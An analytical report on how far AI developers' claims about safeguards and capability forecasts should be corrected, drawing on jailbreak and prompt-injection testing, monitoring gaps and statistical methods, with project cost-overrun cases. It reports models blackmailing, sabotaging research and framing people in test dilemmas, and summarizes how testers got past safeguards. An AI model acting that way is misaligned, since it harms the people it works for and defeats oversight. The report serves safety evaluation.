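Developers publish few numerical predictions of dangerous capability, but they make many claims about how well their safeguards work. Outsiders often test those claims within months, and in most of these tests the safeguards have been weaker than the claims implied. An uplift could correct for this if the claim and the later result measured the same thing, but they seldom do.

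The uplift corrects the claimed failure rate, which is the share of dangerous attempts that get past a safeguard. It is the percentage by which the failure rate found later, by independent testers or in use, exceeds the rate the developer claimed at release.

### Why the correction belongs on the failure rate

Suppose a developer claims its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, and the filter turns out to stop 90%. Of every 10,000 such requests, 1,000 get through instead of 100. The failure rate is ten times as high as claimed, an uplift of 900%, even though the success rate is only about 9% lower.

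The difference matters when a reviewer uses the earlier error to correct a new claim. If a new filter is claimed to stop 99.9% of requests, lowering that success rate by the same 9% gives about 90.8%. The corrected failure rate is then 92 times the claimed one, although the earlier developer was wrong by a factor of only ten. Multiplying the claimed failure rate of 0.1% by ten gives 1%, which matches the size of the earlier error. Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points from the success rate causes much the same problem as lowering it by 9%.

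Multiplying failure rates doesn't work for weak safeguards, because ten times a 20% failure rate is 200%. Multiplying the odds of failure avoids this problem. In the example, the odds rose from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. Multiplying the weak safeguard's odds of 1:4 by 11 gives 11:4, a failure rate of 73%.

Neither method can correct a claim of no failures, since any multiple of zero is zero. Some of the strongest claims take this form. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a model reads. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Those attacks all came from one automated attacker, so they were not a random sample. If they had been, the true failure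 rate could still be as high as about 0.02%, and a reviewer could apply an uplift to that figure.

### How the result depends on the tester

Unlike a benchmark's tasks, which stay the same, attackers change their approach in response to a safeguard until something works, so the same safeguard can fail at different rates against different attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), one attacker broke 2 of 80 scenarios and a stronger one broke 6 of 80 against the same defending model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, whereas most of the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero.

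Testers' attempts are also not a random sample of what real attackers will try. A list of known jailbreaks contains many that developers have already had time to block, and a government team with inside access may be far more capable than most criminals. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that deeper access helped government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses. A later failure rate can therefore exceed the claimed one just because the later testers had better access.

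A safety case may need a different figure from the failure rate per attempt, even if that rate is accurate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Gray Swan ran a contest in which attacks on the most robust model succeeded in 1.47% of conversations, yet contestants broke every model many times. If each conversation had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would probably succeed at least once in 47 tries. If the true rate were ten times higher, five tries would probably be enough. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds a working technique will use it again.

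The failures also differ in severity. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for jailbreaks used in hacking, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Under such a scale, a safeguard with ten minor failures could rank as safer than one with a single critical failure, even though a plain failure rate would rank it as worse.

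### Failures that nobody sees

Data from real use would avoid some of the problems with testers, but developers see only the failures they detect. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, and dividing these cases by the number of attempts would give a failure rate that is too low. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported that the company had reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company was checking its own safeguards.

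A safeguard may also fail because it isn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking filters for biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

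Testing the filters would not have revealed this. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of the dangerous requests it checks, but 2% of all dangerous requests arrive by a route it doesn't cover. The overall failure rate is then 2% plus 1% of the remaining 98%, or about 3%, three times the rate measured in the test. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The August report revised the February risk rating from "very low" to "low". Developers rarely correct an earlier safety assessment in public, but the correction was to a verbal rating rather than a numerical estimate of risk.

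Developers' monitoring of their own systems can have similar gaps. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, which cites Anthropic's own account, the company took about three months to detect an incident that occurred in April 2026. Anthropic began checking its evaluation transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) also found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents.

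### What developers claimed and what testers found

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that filter users' requests and the model's answers, have one of the longest public records. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic tested an updated version, which refused far fewer, on artificially generated attacks. In those tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, then found one universal jailbreak.

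The bounty result contradicts any claim that the classifiers were unbreakable, but it does not include a second failure rate to compare with 4.4%. The version that people had attacked for thousands of hours was also different from the version with the acceptable refusal rate. The same problem arose in May 2025, when Anthropic supported its case for a new model's safeguards partly with tests of earlier versions of the classifiers.

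In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on a newer system without finding a universal jailbreak that consistently extracted detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A month later, AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The failure of human testers to find a jailbreak is weaker evidence of a system's robustness once attackers can automate the search.

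Because skilled testers nearly always succeed eventually, AISI measures how much effort they need. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tried. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimates how much money an unsophisticated attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools. The table also includes AISI's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as the think tank CNAS recounts it in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

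| System | Tester | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model, tested for biological misuse | AISI | 10 minutes |
| A leading model released six months later, same test | AISI | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Within 6 hours |
| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |

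These results show that some safeguards have improved a great deal, but the strength of the next one is still hard to predict. AISI found that a model's capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. How much effort the company had put into its defences mattered more. Protection also varies within a single model. In Davies's *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher says that one model's safeguards took about five hours to break for biology and ten minutes for other harmful content. An uplift based on the biology safeguards could therefore be far too small for the others. Models with public weights need a separate reference class, because users can train away refusals with few resources and remove any filters.

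Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, shows how hard it can be to agree on whether a claim has failed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic reported that no one had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing, and predicted that someone probably would eventually.

The US government restricted access to Fable 5 three days after its release. Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and pointed out that weaker models could find the same flaws. CNAS noted in late June that the severity of the bypass was still disputed. A claim that nobody would find a universal jailbreak would still have been true, but a claim that nobody would get past the safeguards at all would have been false within days.

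Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That result covers one known technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier will block new ones. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests. A developer can nearly always lower a safeguard's failure rate by refusing more requests, so a reviewer who compares claimed and later failure rates needs to check that the refusal rate hasn't changed.

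Counts of old jailbreaks that still work also suggest that safeguards have improved. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The counts come from a company that collects jailbreaks. Its tests of Fable 5 ended early when Anthropic suspended access, so 11 is a minimum.

### Safeguards built by training

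A developer can also train a model to behave well instead of relying on a filter. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied how far the effects of such training extend. Its main test placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did so in 22% of cases on average.

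The researchers then trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate to 15%. Examples that more often included the AI's ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits of a wider range of situations. A developer that reported the 22-fold reduction on the test as a general improvement in the model's behaviour would have been badly wrong.

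The researchers got better results when they instead trained the model to advise users facing their own ethical dilemmas, a task quite unlike the test. This achieved the same improvement on the test with about 1/28 as much training text, and the model also did better on the audits. Two models with the same failure rate on the test therefore needed different corrections. To choose the right correction, a reviewer would have to know how closely the training had resembled the test, and couldn't learn that from the score.

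Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which lacked that training. The audits can't supply a true failure rate either, since they cover a limited set of situations and use a different scale from the test. Dividing one score by the other would not give a meaningful uplift.

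### What correction the record supports

The evidence favours raising claimed failure rates, partly because of how people collect it. Later testers can find weaknesses that the developer missed, and they have more reason to publish successful attacks than failed ones. FAR.AI's results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are a useful exception because they include failed attacks.

How large the correction should be is unclear. For the large developers' released safeguards, there is no clear public case of a claimed failure rate and a later one on the same measure. The closest evidence is from the re-tested academic defences, whose failure rates rose about 90-fold if "near zero" meant 1%. However, the re-tests tested each defence on its own, and companies usually combine several. In the prompt injection comparison, a stronger attacker raised the failure rate threefold. Applied to a claimed failure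 rate of 1%, these factors give anything from 3% to 90%, a range too wide to decide whether a model is safe to release.

Expert forecasts don't reduce the uncertainty about how accurate claims about safeguards have been. In its biosecurity survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how much safeguards would lower the risk from AI, but the answers are about the chance of a rare disaster, so there is no usable outcome to check them against.

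So far, the record suggests that claimed failure rates tend to be too low, but it doesn't establish by how much. A reviewer can treat a claimed rate as a minimum and check whether the safety case would still hold if the rate were ten times as high, though the factor of ten would be a judgement rather than a measured uplift. HM Treasury told officials to run a similar test of how far a project's benefits could fall.

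Measuring an uplift for safeguard claims would require developers to make claims that someone else could score. For example, a developer might predict that FAR.AI's current tools would not find a universal jailbreak in the developer's next model for less than $10,000. FAR.AI could test this soon after release, and a few years of such predictions would produce a set of errors in a common unit. But FAR.AI plans to update its attacks as real ones improve, so it would have to keep running the old tools alongside the new ones. Otherwise, a change in the tools would look like an error in the developer's forecast.

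## How to calculate an uplift for a capability forecast

An uplift can be calculated by hand in a few minutes from a list of past forecasts and their outcomes. It is harder to decide which past errors to include, what scale to express them on, and how much to rely on a short list. No developer has published enough numerical forecasts for a real list, so the main example uses invented figures.

### The steps

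1. Fix the quantity and the date. A usable forecast names the test, its version, the success rate and the day on which someone will check the result. The past forecasts should look about as far ahead as the new one, because errors tend to grow with distance.
2. Express each past error as a ratio, the outturn divided by the forecast. A ratio of 2 means that the model turned out twice as capable as expected. The uplift is the ratio minus 1, so a ratio of 1.4 is an uplift of 40%.
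3. Choose the reference class by a written rule, without looking at the ratios. Forecasts that were too high stay in.
4. Put the ratios in order, from smallest to largest.
5. Pick a percentile. P80 is the smallest ratio that at least 80% of the past cases did not exceed. For British transport schemes, Oxford Global Projects suggests P50, P65 and P80 as the low, middle and high choices.
6. Multiply the new forecast by the ratio at that percentile.
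7. Compare the result with the capability threshold.

### Ratios, doublings and odds

Ratios suit time horizons because time horizons grow exponentially. An error of eight hours is enormous for a forecast of one hour but minor for a forecast of 100 hours, whereas a ratio of 2 means much the same in both cases. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the error in doublings, so the error is +1 if the actual time horizon was twice the forecast and −1 if it was half. Doublings also convert into time. If time horizons double every seven months, an error of +1 means that the capability arrived seven months earlier than forecast.

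Percentage scores need odds instead, as the failure rates of safeguards did, because a ratio can push them past 100%. Suppose an earlier model scored 60% against a forecast of 40%. The odds rose from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25. For a new forecast of 80%, multiplying the odds of 4:1 by 2.25 gives 9:1, a score of 90%. Statisticians usually do this with log-odds, because adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds:

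log-odds of a score s = ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

The choice of scale can change the uplifted forecast substantially. In the 2025 survey, the forecast for Cybench was 62% and the result was 82%. That error raises a 40% forecast to 53% if applied as a ratio of scores, or to 65% if applied as a ratio of odds. The odds method assumes that going from 40% to 65% takes about as much progress as going from 62% to 82%, which may be false for a particular test. With enough past errors, a reviewer could check which scale makes the errors on easy and hard tests most similar.

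Some scores need adjusting first. A model can get about 25% on a four-option test by guessing, and faulty questions can keep the best possible score below 100%, so the analyst should rescale scores to run from the guessing level to the achievable maximum. Scores of 0% and 100% also need adjusting, because their log-odds are infinite. Adding half a success and half a failure to the results fixes this. For example, a model that solves none of 50 tasks gets 0.5 out of 51, or about 1%.

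When the forecast is a date, the natural ratio is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait. If a developer expects a model to cross a threshold in 12 months and it takes 9, the ratio is 0.75. A small ratio is dangerous because it means the capability arrived earlier than predicted, so the cautious choice is P20 instead of P80.

### An invented example

A developer forecasts that in a year's time its best model will have a time horizon of 16 hours at a 50% success rate. Its safety case holds only if the time horizon stays below a capability threshold of 40 hours. The developer has made fourteen earlier one-year forecasts of the same quantity, with these ratios of outturn to forecast:

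0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.4, 2.7, 3.5

Ten of the fourteen forecasts were too low. The median ratio is 1.4, halfway between the seventh and eighth. The eleventh ratio covers only 11 of the 14 cases (79%), so the analyst uses the twelfth for P80.

| Correction | Ratio | Corrected forecast | Against the 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 16 hours | Below |
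| P50 | 1.4 | 22.4 hours | Below |
| P80 | 2.4 | 38.4 hours | Below |
| Largest past ratio | 3.5 | 56 hours | Above |

The safety case holds at P80, with the corrected forecast 1.6 hours below its threshold. That margin is much smaller than the uncertainty in measuring a time horizon, which one reanalysis of METR's data estimated at a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the twelfth ratio had been 2.6, the corrected forecast would have been 41.6 hours and the case would have failed.

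A reviewer can also work backwards from the threshold, which is 2.5 times the forecast. Two of the fourteen past ratios were above 2.5, so judging by this record, the model has roughly a one in seven chance of crossing the threshold.

### How far to trust P80

The twelfth ratio is only an estimate of the true P80, the value that 80% of the developer's errors would fall at or below if it kept making forecasts under the same conditions. Another fourteen forecasts would have produced a different list of ratios. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks published a method for bounding the true value without assuming a particular shape for the distribution.

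By definition, each error has a probability p of falling at or below the true percentile p. If the errors are independent, the probability that all n of them do so is pⁿ. In every other case, the largest error lies above the true percentile, so:

confidence that the largest error exceeds percentile p = 1 − pⁿ

For fourteen errors and P80, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or 95.6%. The largest ratio, 3.5, is therefore a 95% confidence bound on P80, and a reviewer who wants that much confidence has to compare 56 hours with the threshold. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2005) notes that engineers sometimes misinterpret this formula. It gives the chance that the largest error lies above the true percentile, not the chance that the next error will stay below 3.5, which is 14 in 15, or about 93%.

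| Percentile | Confidence from 10 cases | Confidence from 20 cases | Cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P80 | 89% | 99% | 14 |
| P90 | 65% | 88% | 29 |
| P95 | 40% | 64% | 59 |

Flyvbjerg's usual minimum of ten cases is therefore slightly too few for P80 and far too few for P95. Oxford Global Projects now considers any reference class of fewer than 20 cases too small.

Nuclear engineers use the formula to decide how many times to run a simulation of an accident. If the highest temperature in 59 runs stays within the limit, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible runs would also stay within it. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a handbook from Spain's nuclear regulator, gives this "95/95" level as the standard.

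The largest value is a cautious bound, but it varies widely from sample to sample. Pál and Makai drew 1,000 samples of 58 values from a known distribution whose 95th percentile was about 28. The largest value exceeded 28 in 949 samples, as the formula predicts, but it ranged from 23 to 132. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) found that the largest of 59 values tended to overshoot the true 95th percentile substantially, by 41% in one test. A developer could reasonably object to a release decision that depends on its single worst forecast.

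With 22 cases, the second-largest ratio gives 95% confidence for P80, so one extreme forecast no longer sets the bound. With only 14 cases, the second-largest ratio, 2.7, gives 80% confidence and a corrected forecast of 43.2 hours, which is still above the threshold. The third-largest ratio gives a corrected forecast of 38.4 hours, which is below the threshold, but with only 55% confidence that it is high enough.

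Pál and Makai prefer to count how many results stay within the limit. In the example, twelve of the fourteen past ratios are below 2.5. If the errors are independent, we can be 95% confident only that the model would stay under the threshold in at least 61% of such forecasts. The best estimate of the chance of a crossing is still one in seven, but the data are also consistent with a chance as high as 39%.

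*An Ex-Ante Method to Verify Commercial U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Decommissioning Cost* (Lordan-Perret, Bärenbold and colleagues, 2022) applied Wilks' formula to a real reference class of nine American nuclear plants whose owners had finished or nearly finished dismantling them. Costs ranged from 10% below the estimate to 124% above it. Linear interpolation between the ordered overruns gave a P80 uplift of 57%, while a smooth curve fitted to all nine gave 48%. The rule in step 5, which uses the overrun of an actual case, would give 67%. We can be 87% confident that P80 is no higher than the largest overrun, 124%. With so few cases, the method of calculating the percentile matters almost as much as the data, so a developer should fix both the method and the percentile in advance.

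### Errors that move together

Wilks' formula assumes independent errors. Nuclear engineers can ensure independence by drawing the inputs to each simulation at random, but forecasters can't, because the same breakthroughs and delays affect every capability forecast for a given year. Forecasts for fourteen different tests in one year are therefore much weaker evidence than one forecast a year for fourteen years.

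If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the average of n errors is only as informative as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty forecasts with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 count as 20 ÷ 6.7, or about 3, independent forecasts. Collecting more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 3.3 here.

The formula applies to an average, and correlation weakens a bound on a percentile less. Suppose the errors in the invented record, measured in doublings, came from a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3 between them. The confidence that the largest error exceeds the true P80 would then fall from 96% to about 79%, the same as for seven independent forecasts. The 56-hour figure would no longer be a 95% bound, and the record contains no larger ratio to replace it.

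Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for capability forecasts. Measuring it would take several years of data, because a single year can't show how much errors vary from year to year. Until then, a reviewer could treat each year as one case and use that year's median error. Six years of forecasts would bound P80 with 74% confidence, however many tests the developer forecast each year. This discards some information but avoids counting one surprise many times.

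### Broad and narrow classes

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and identified the tension between broad and narrow classes as one of its main problems. One of those articles, a study of 52 projects, found that matching projects on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but left the classes so small that the results were less reliable.

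Suppose that four of the fourteen forecasts in the invented record concerned hacking tasks, with ratios of 1.2, 2.4, 2.7 and 3.5, and that the new forecast does too. The median for hacking alone is 2.55, which raises the 16-hour forecast to 40.8 hours. This puts the model over the threshold at P50, although the full class of fourteen keeps it under at P80. But with only four hacking ratios, we can be just 59% confident that the largest is at least as high as the true P80 for hacking.

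Oxford Global Projects, like Flyvbjerg before it, uses statistical tests to decide whether to split a reference class. When it compared British and foreign roads, three tests found a significant difference and one did not. With 202 British roads available, it recommended using only those. Its main test compares the ranks of the values in two groups. Applied to the hacking forecasts and the other ten, this test gives a probability of about 4% that a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance. That would be moderate evidence for a split if the analyst had planned the comparison in advance.

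The result would be much weaker evidence if the analyst had tried several splits and reported the most striking one. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book by an engineer who builds trading systems, describes how strategies he had selected from many attempts looked excellent on past data and then failed. Saks argues that AI forecasters should widen their ranges to allow for similar searching. He predicted that his own correction would widen one well-known forecast's range by a factor of at least 2.3, but when he calculated it, the factor was 1.285. He acknowledges that the financial formula he adapted assumes independent data from a process that doesn't change, and that AI progress meets neither condition.

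Lordan-Perret and colleagues chose a narrow reference class. From twelve candidate sites, they dropped a plant with a different type of reactor, one that had passed to a different regulator, and one with inadequate records. Separating the two remaining reactor designs would also have been reasonable, but they had too few plants. Something entirely new may have no narrow reference class. One article in Cantarelli and colleagues' review considers fusion power plants, which nobody has yet built, and recommends comparing them with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. A developer forecasting a capability that no model has shown could do the same, but it would have to defend its view of what counts as similar.

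Bayesian pooling is a compromise between the two classes. The analyst starts from the average error in the broad class and moves towards the average in the narrow class as its cases accumulate. In the simplest version, the weight on the narrow class is:

w = n ÷ (n + σ² ÷ τ²)

Here n is the number of cases in the narrow class, σ² is the variance of individual errors within a type of task, and τ² is the variance between the average errors of different types. If the average errors differ greatly, τ² is large and the narrow class gets most of the weight.

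In the example, the four hacking forecasts were too low by an average of 1.19 doublings, and all fourteen forecasts by an average of 0.53. If σ² is four times τ², the hacking average gets a weight of one half. The pooled error is then 0.86 doublings, a factor of about 1.8, which gives a corrected forecast of 29 hours. If the two variances are equal, the weight rises to 0.8 and the forecast to 33 hours. Estimating τ² requires errors from many types of task, and with only two or three types the estimate is largely a matter of judgement. Correlated errors lower the effective n, which reduces the weight on the narrow class.

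These figures correct only for the typical error. A pooled P80 would be higher because it also has to account for the spread of individual errors and uncertainty about the average.

Other analysts weight each past case by its similarity to the new one. This keeps every case but reduces the effective sample size. If the four hacking forecasts count fully and the other ten count one-fifth each, the record is equivalent to about eight equally weighted cases. Choosing the weights also takes judgement. Cantarelli and colleagues found promising results for both pooling and weighting, but little testing of either. The study in which a Bayesian combination beat both of its inputs used simulated decisions rather than real projects.

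### Recalibrating a whole forecast

A developer may forecast a range of outcomes with a probability for each, instead of a single number. A reviewer can then correct the probabilities with a method from software engineering. Engineers had several mathematical models for predicting when a program would next fail, but none was accurate for every program. Brocklehurst, Chan, Littlewood and colleagues proposed a correction in *Recalibrating software reliability models* (1990).

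For each past prediction, they looked up the probability the model had given to a failure by the time the failure happened. If the predictions are sound, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the probabilities bunch together, their pattern shows how to adjust the probabilities in the next prediction. Prieto applied the same check to the Metaculus tournament by calculating the percentile at which each result fell.

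Suppose only 70% of a developer's past results fell at or below the 90th percentile of its forecasts. The reviewer then treats the 90th percentile of the next forecast as P70. To find P80, the reviewer looks for the forecast percentile at or below which 80% of past results fell. If that was the 96th, the corrected P80 is the value at the 96th percentile of the next forecast.

This method improves on a fixed ratio because it gives a larger correction in hours to a forecast with more stated uncertainty. It also assumes that the developer's forecasts keep going wrong in the same way. Brocklehurst and colleagues tested that assumption by building each correction only from earlier predictions and checking it against the failures that followed, and found that the corrections usually helped. But a program under test can fail more than a hundred times, which provides far more data than the handful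 of comparable capability forecasts a developer may make in a year. The method also fails if the actual result lies outside the range the developer thought possible, because there is no stated percentile to relabel.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a limit on the error of the next forecast without assuming that the forecasting method is accurate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a common version. The analyst builds a predictor from half of the data, measures its n errors on the other half, and ranks them from smallest to largest. The limit is the error at position p(n + 1), rounded up, where p is the desired probability that the next error falls within the limit.

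The developer in the example already has a forecasting method, so all fourteen errors can go into the second step. For an 80% limit, the position is 0.8 × 15 = 12. The twelfth ratio is 2.4, so the corrected forecast is again 38.4 hours. This works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the fifteen places in the combined order, so it has a 12 in 15 chance of being no larger than the twelfth past error. A 90% limit needs the fourteenth ratio and gives 56 hours. A 95% limit would need a fifteenth ratio, but there are only fourteen. The method needs at least 19 past forecasts to give a 95% limit.

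The 80% is an average over all the records the developer might have had. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) distinguishes this average from a guarantee about the record the developer actually has. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that the variation in coverage between records depends only on the chosen probability and the number of past cases. With fourteen cases, a limit that nominally covers 80% of future errors will, nine times out of ten, cover between 61% and 94% of them. With 100 cases, the range narrows to between 73% and 86%.

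Wilks' bound offers the second kind of guarantee, which *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) traces back to his 1941 work. A reviewer of a single safety case has one record and one decision to make, so Wilks' bound is the more suitable of the two, though it gives a higher corrected forecast.

Conformal prediction requires the old errors and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is a weaker condition than independence, and correlated errors can meet it if the new error shares the correlation. Fourteen errors from two unusual years and the error of a new forecast for a third year would not be exchangeable, because the surprises of those two years affected the old errors but not the new one. The condition would also fail if the developer had tuned its forecasting method on the same fourteen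 outcomes, because tuning would make the past errors smaller than the next one is likely to be.

A change in the pace of progress would also break exchangeability. A reviewer can check for one by sorting the errors by date. If the four largest ratios in the example were also the four most recent, which has a one in 1,001 chance under exchangeability, neither the 38-hour nor the 56-hour figure would be reliable.

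## How uplifts are reduced and gamed

A team can reasonably ask for a smaller uplift than past errors imply if it has improved its methods, but it may also ask just to get its project approved. British officials have had a rule for handling such requests since 2003. In Edinburgh, a company building a tram line used the rule to argue for cutting its uplift from 44% to 24%, and later dropped the uplift altogether.

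### The Treasury's reduction rule

Under HM Treasury's guidance, an official starts from the upper bound for the project's type and lowers it for each cause of overrun that the project has under control. Each cause gets a reduction factor, the share of it judged to be under control, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The guidance calls this a "mitigation factor". The official multiplies it by the cause's share of past overruns and adds up the results:

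reduced uplift = starting uplift × (1 − sum of (share × reduction factor))

HM Treasury's example is a specialist hospital that planners expect to cost £100 million. As a non-standard building, it starts with an uplift of 51%.

| Cause of overrun | Share of uplift | Reduction factor | Portion removed | Reason given | Cost of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor contractors | 5% | 1.0 | 5% | Only firms that have delivered such a project may bid | £0 |
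| Complex design | 3% | 1.0 | 3% | The design recently worked on a similar project | £140,000 |
| Inadequate business case | 23% | 0.4 | 9.2% | The early case is sound but needs more detail | £700,000 |
| Poor information about the project | 6% | 1.0 | 6% | Researchers have already studied demand | £10,000 |
| Site problems | 1% | 1.0 | 1% | Surveyors investigated the site within the last five years | £40,000 |

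The five causes remove about 24% of the uplift, which leaves an uplift of 39%. The estimate falls from £151 million to £139 million, or just under £140 million with the cost of the controls. Spending £890,000 on precautions therefore takes £12 million off the estimate. This is excellent value if the precautions work, but it also creates a strong incentive to claim the reduction even when they don't.

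HM Treasury requires "clear and tangible evidence" for each reduction and says that someone independent should verify it. A verifier can confirm that surveyors visited the site, but would find it much harder to confirm that the visit will prevent the predicted share of an overrun, because those shares are largely opinion.

The guidance also gives teams a motive to claim reductions, because officials should withhold approval or attach conditions if a project's uplift is still high. The team itself usually proposes the reduction factors.

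### The Edinburgh tram

The City of Edinburgh Council set up a company, tie Limited, to build a tram line from the airport to Newhaven. The budget was £545 million, of which the Scottish government provided £500 million. The project went badly wrong, and the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry later investigated why. Its chapter on forecasting, *Risk and optimism bias*, traces the uplift through successive business cases.

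In a draft business case of May 2005, the available funding exceeded tie's base estimate by 54%, so whether the project looked affordable depended on the uplift tie chose.

| Basis for the uplift | Uplift | Within the 54% margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Rail, 2004 transport guidance, P50 | 40% | Yes |
| Standard civil engineering, Treasury guidance | 44% | Yes |
| Rail, 2004 transport guidance, P80 | 57% | No |
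| Non-standard civil engineering, Treasury guidance | 66% | No |

The company classed the tram as standard civil engineering. Flyvbjerg and Budzier point out in their *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) that the evidence for this class came from three road projects. In the business case, tie attributed the choice to advice from the Mott MacDonald study team. But its risk manager told the inquiry that the higher uplift "would just compromise the deliverability of the system".

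The company then applied reduction factors, which cut the uplift from 44% to 24%. The manager responsible for each risk judged how far it was under control, and tie averaged these judgements. Arup, an engineering firm that had reviewed an earlier version of the business case, had already warned that averaging probably made the uplift too low.

By the time tie awarded the contracts, it expected to need almost no uplift, mainly because of how it planned to buy the work. It would finish the design and move underground pipes and cables first, so that builders could offer a firm price. Flyvbjerg and Budzier note that procurement accounted for only 2% of the uplift for non-standard civil engineering. Under the Treasury's rule, perfect procurement would have lowered a 66% uplift by 1.3 percentage points. Some of tie's measures, such as finishing the design early, might count under other causes,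 but they were only plans. When tie signed the contracts in May 2008, the design was incomplete and many of the pipes and cables had not been moved.

The final business case of December 2007 contained no uplift. It relied on tie's own analysis of the risks, which produced an allowance of 15% at P90. The company argued that this was more cautious than the official method for that stage, which was to take the average risk and add 6% of the resulting total. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked the argument with tie's own figures for the full scheme:

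official method: £38.6 million + 6% × £567.0 million = £72.6 million

tie's P90 allowance: £51.6 million

The supposedly stricter allowance was £21 million smaller. The 2004 transport guidance set the P90 uplift for rail projects at 68%, so an analysis that produced 15% should have raised doubts. Asking for a higher percentile doesn't help if the people estimating the risks are optimistic about all of them.

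The line opened in 2014, almost three years late, and stopped short of Newhaven. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* puts the line's cost at about £836 million, including some borrowing costs. Before that figure was available, Flyvbjerg and Budzier estimated the overrun at 52% in real terms. This was not extreme for a rail project, and slightly less than the P80 uplift of 57%. Adding 57% to the base estimate in the final business case would have given about £705 million, far more than the council had.

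The inquiry blamed the tram's failure on tie's departures from its own plan for awarding the work, so an uplift would not have prevented the delay. A realistic estimate might have led the council to renegotiate the contract, build less or check more carefully, although the inquiry accepted that this was speculation.

### Deception, error and routine

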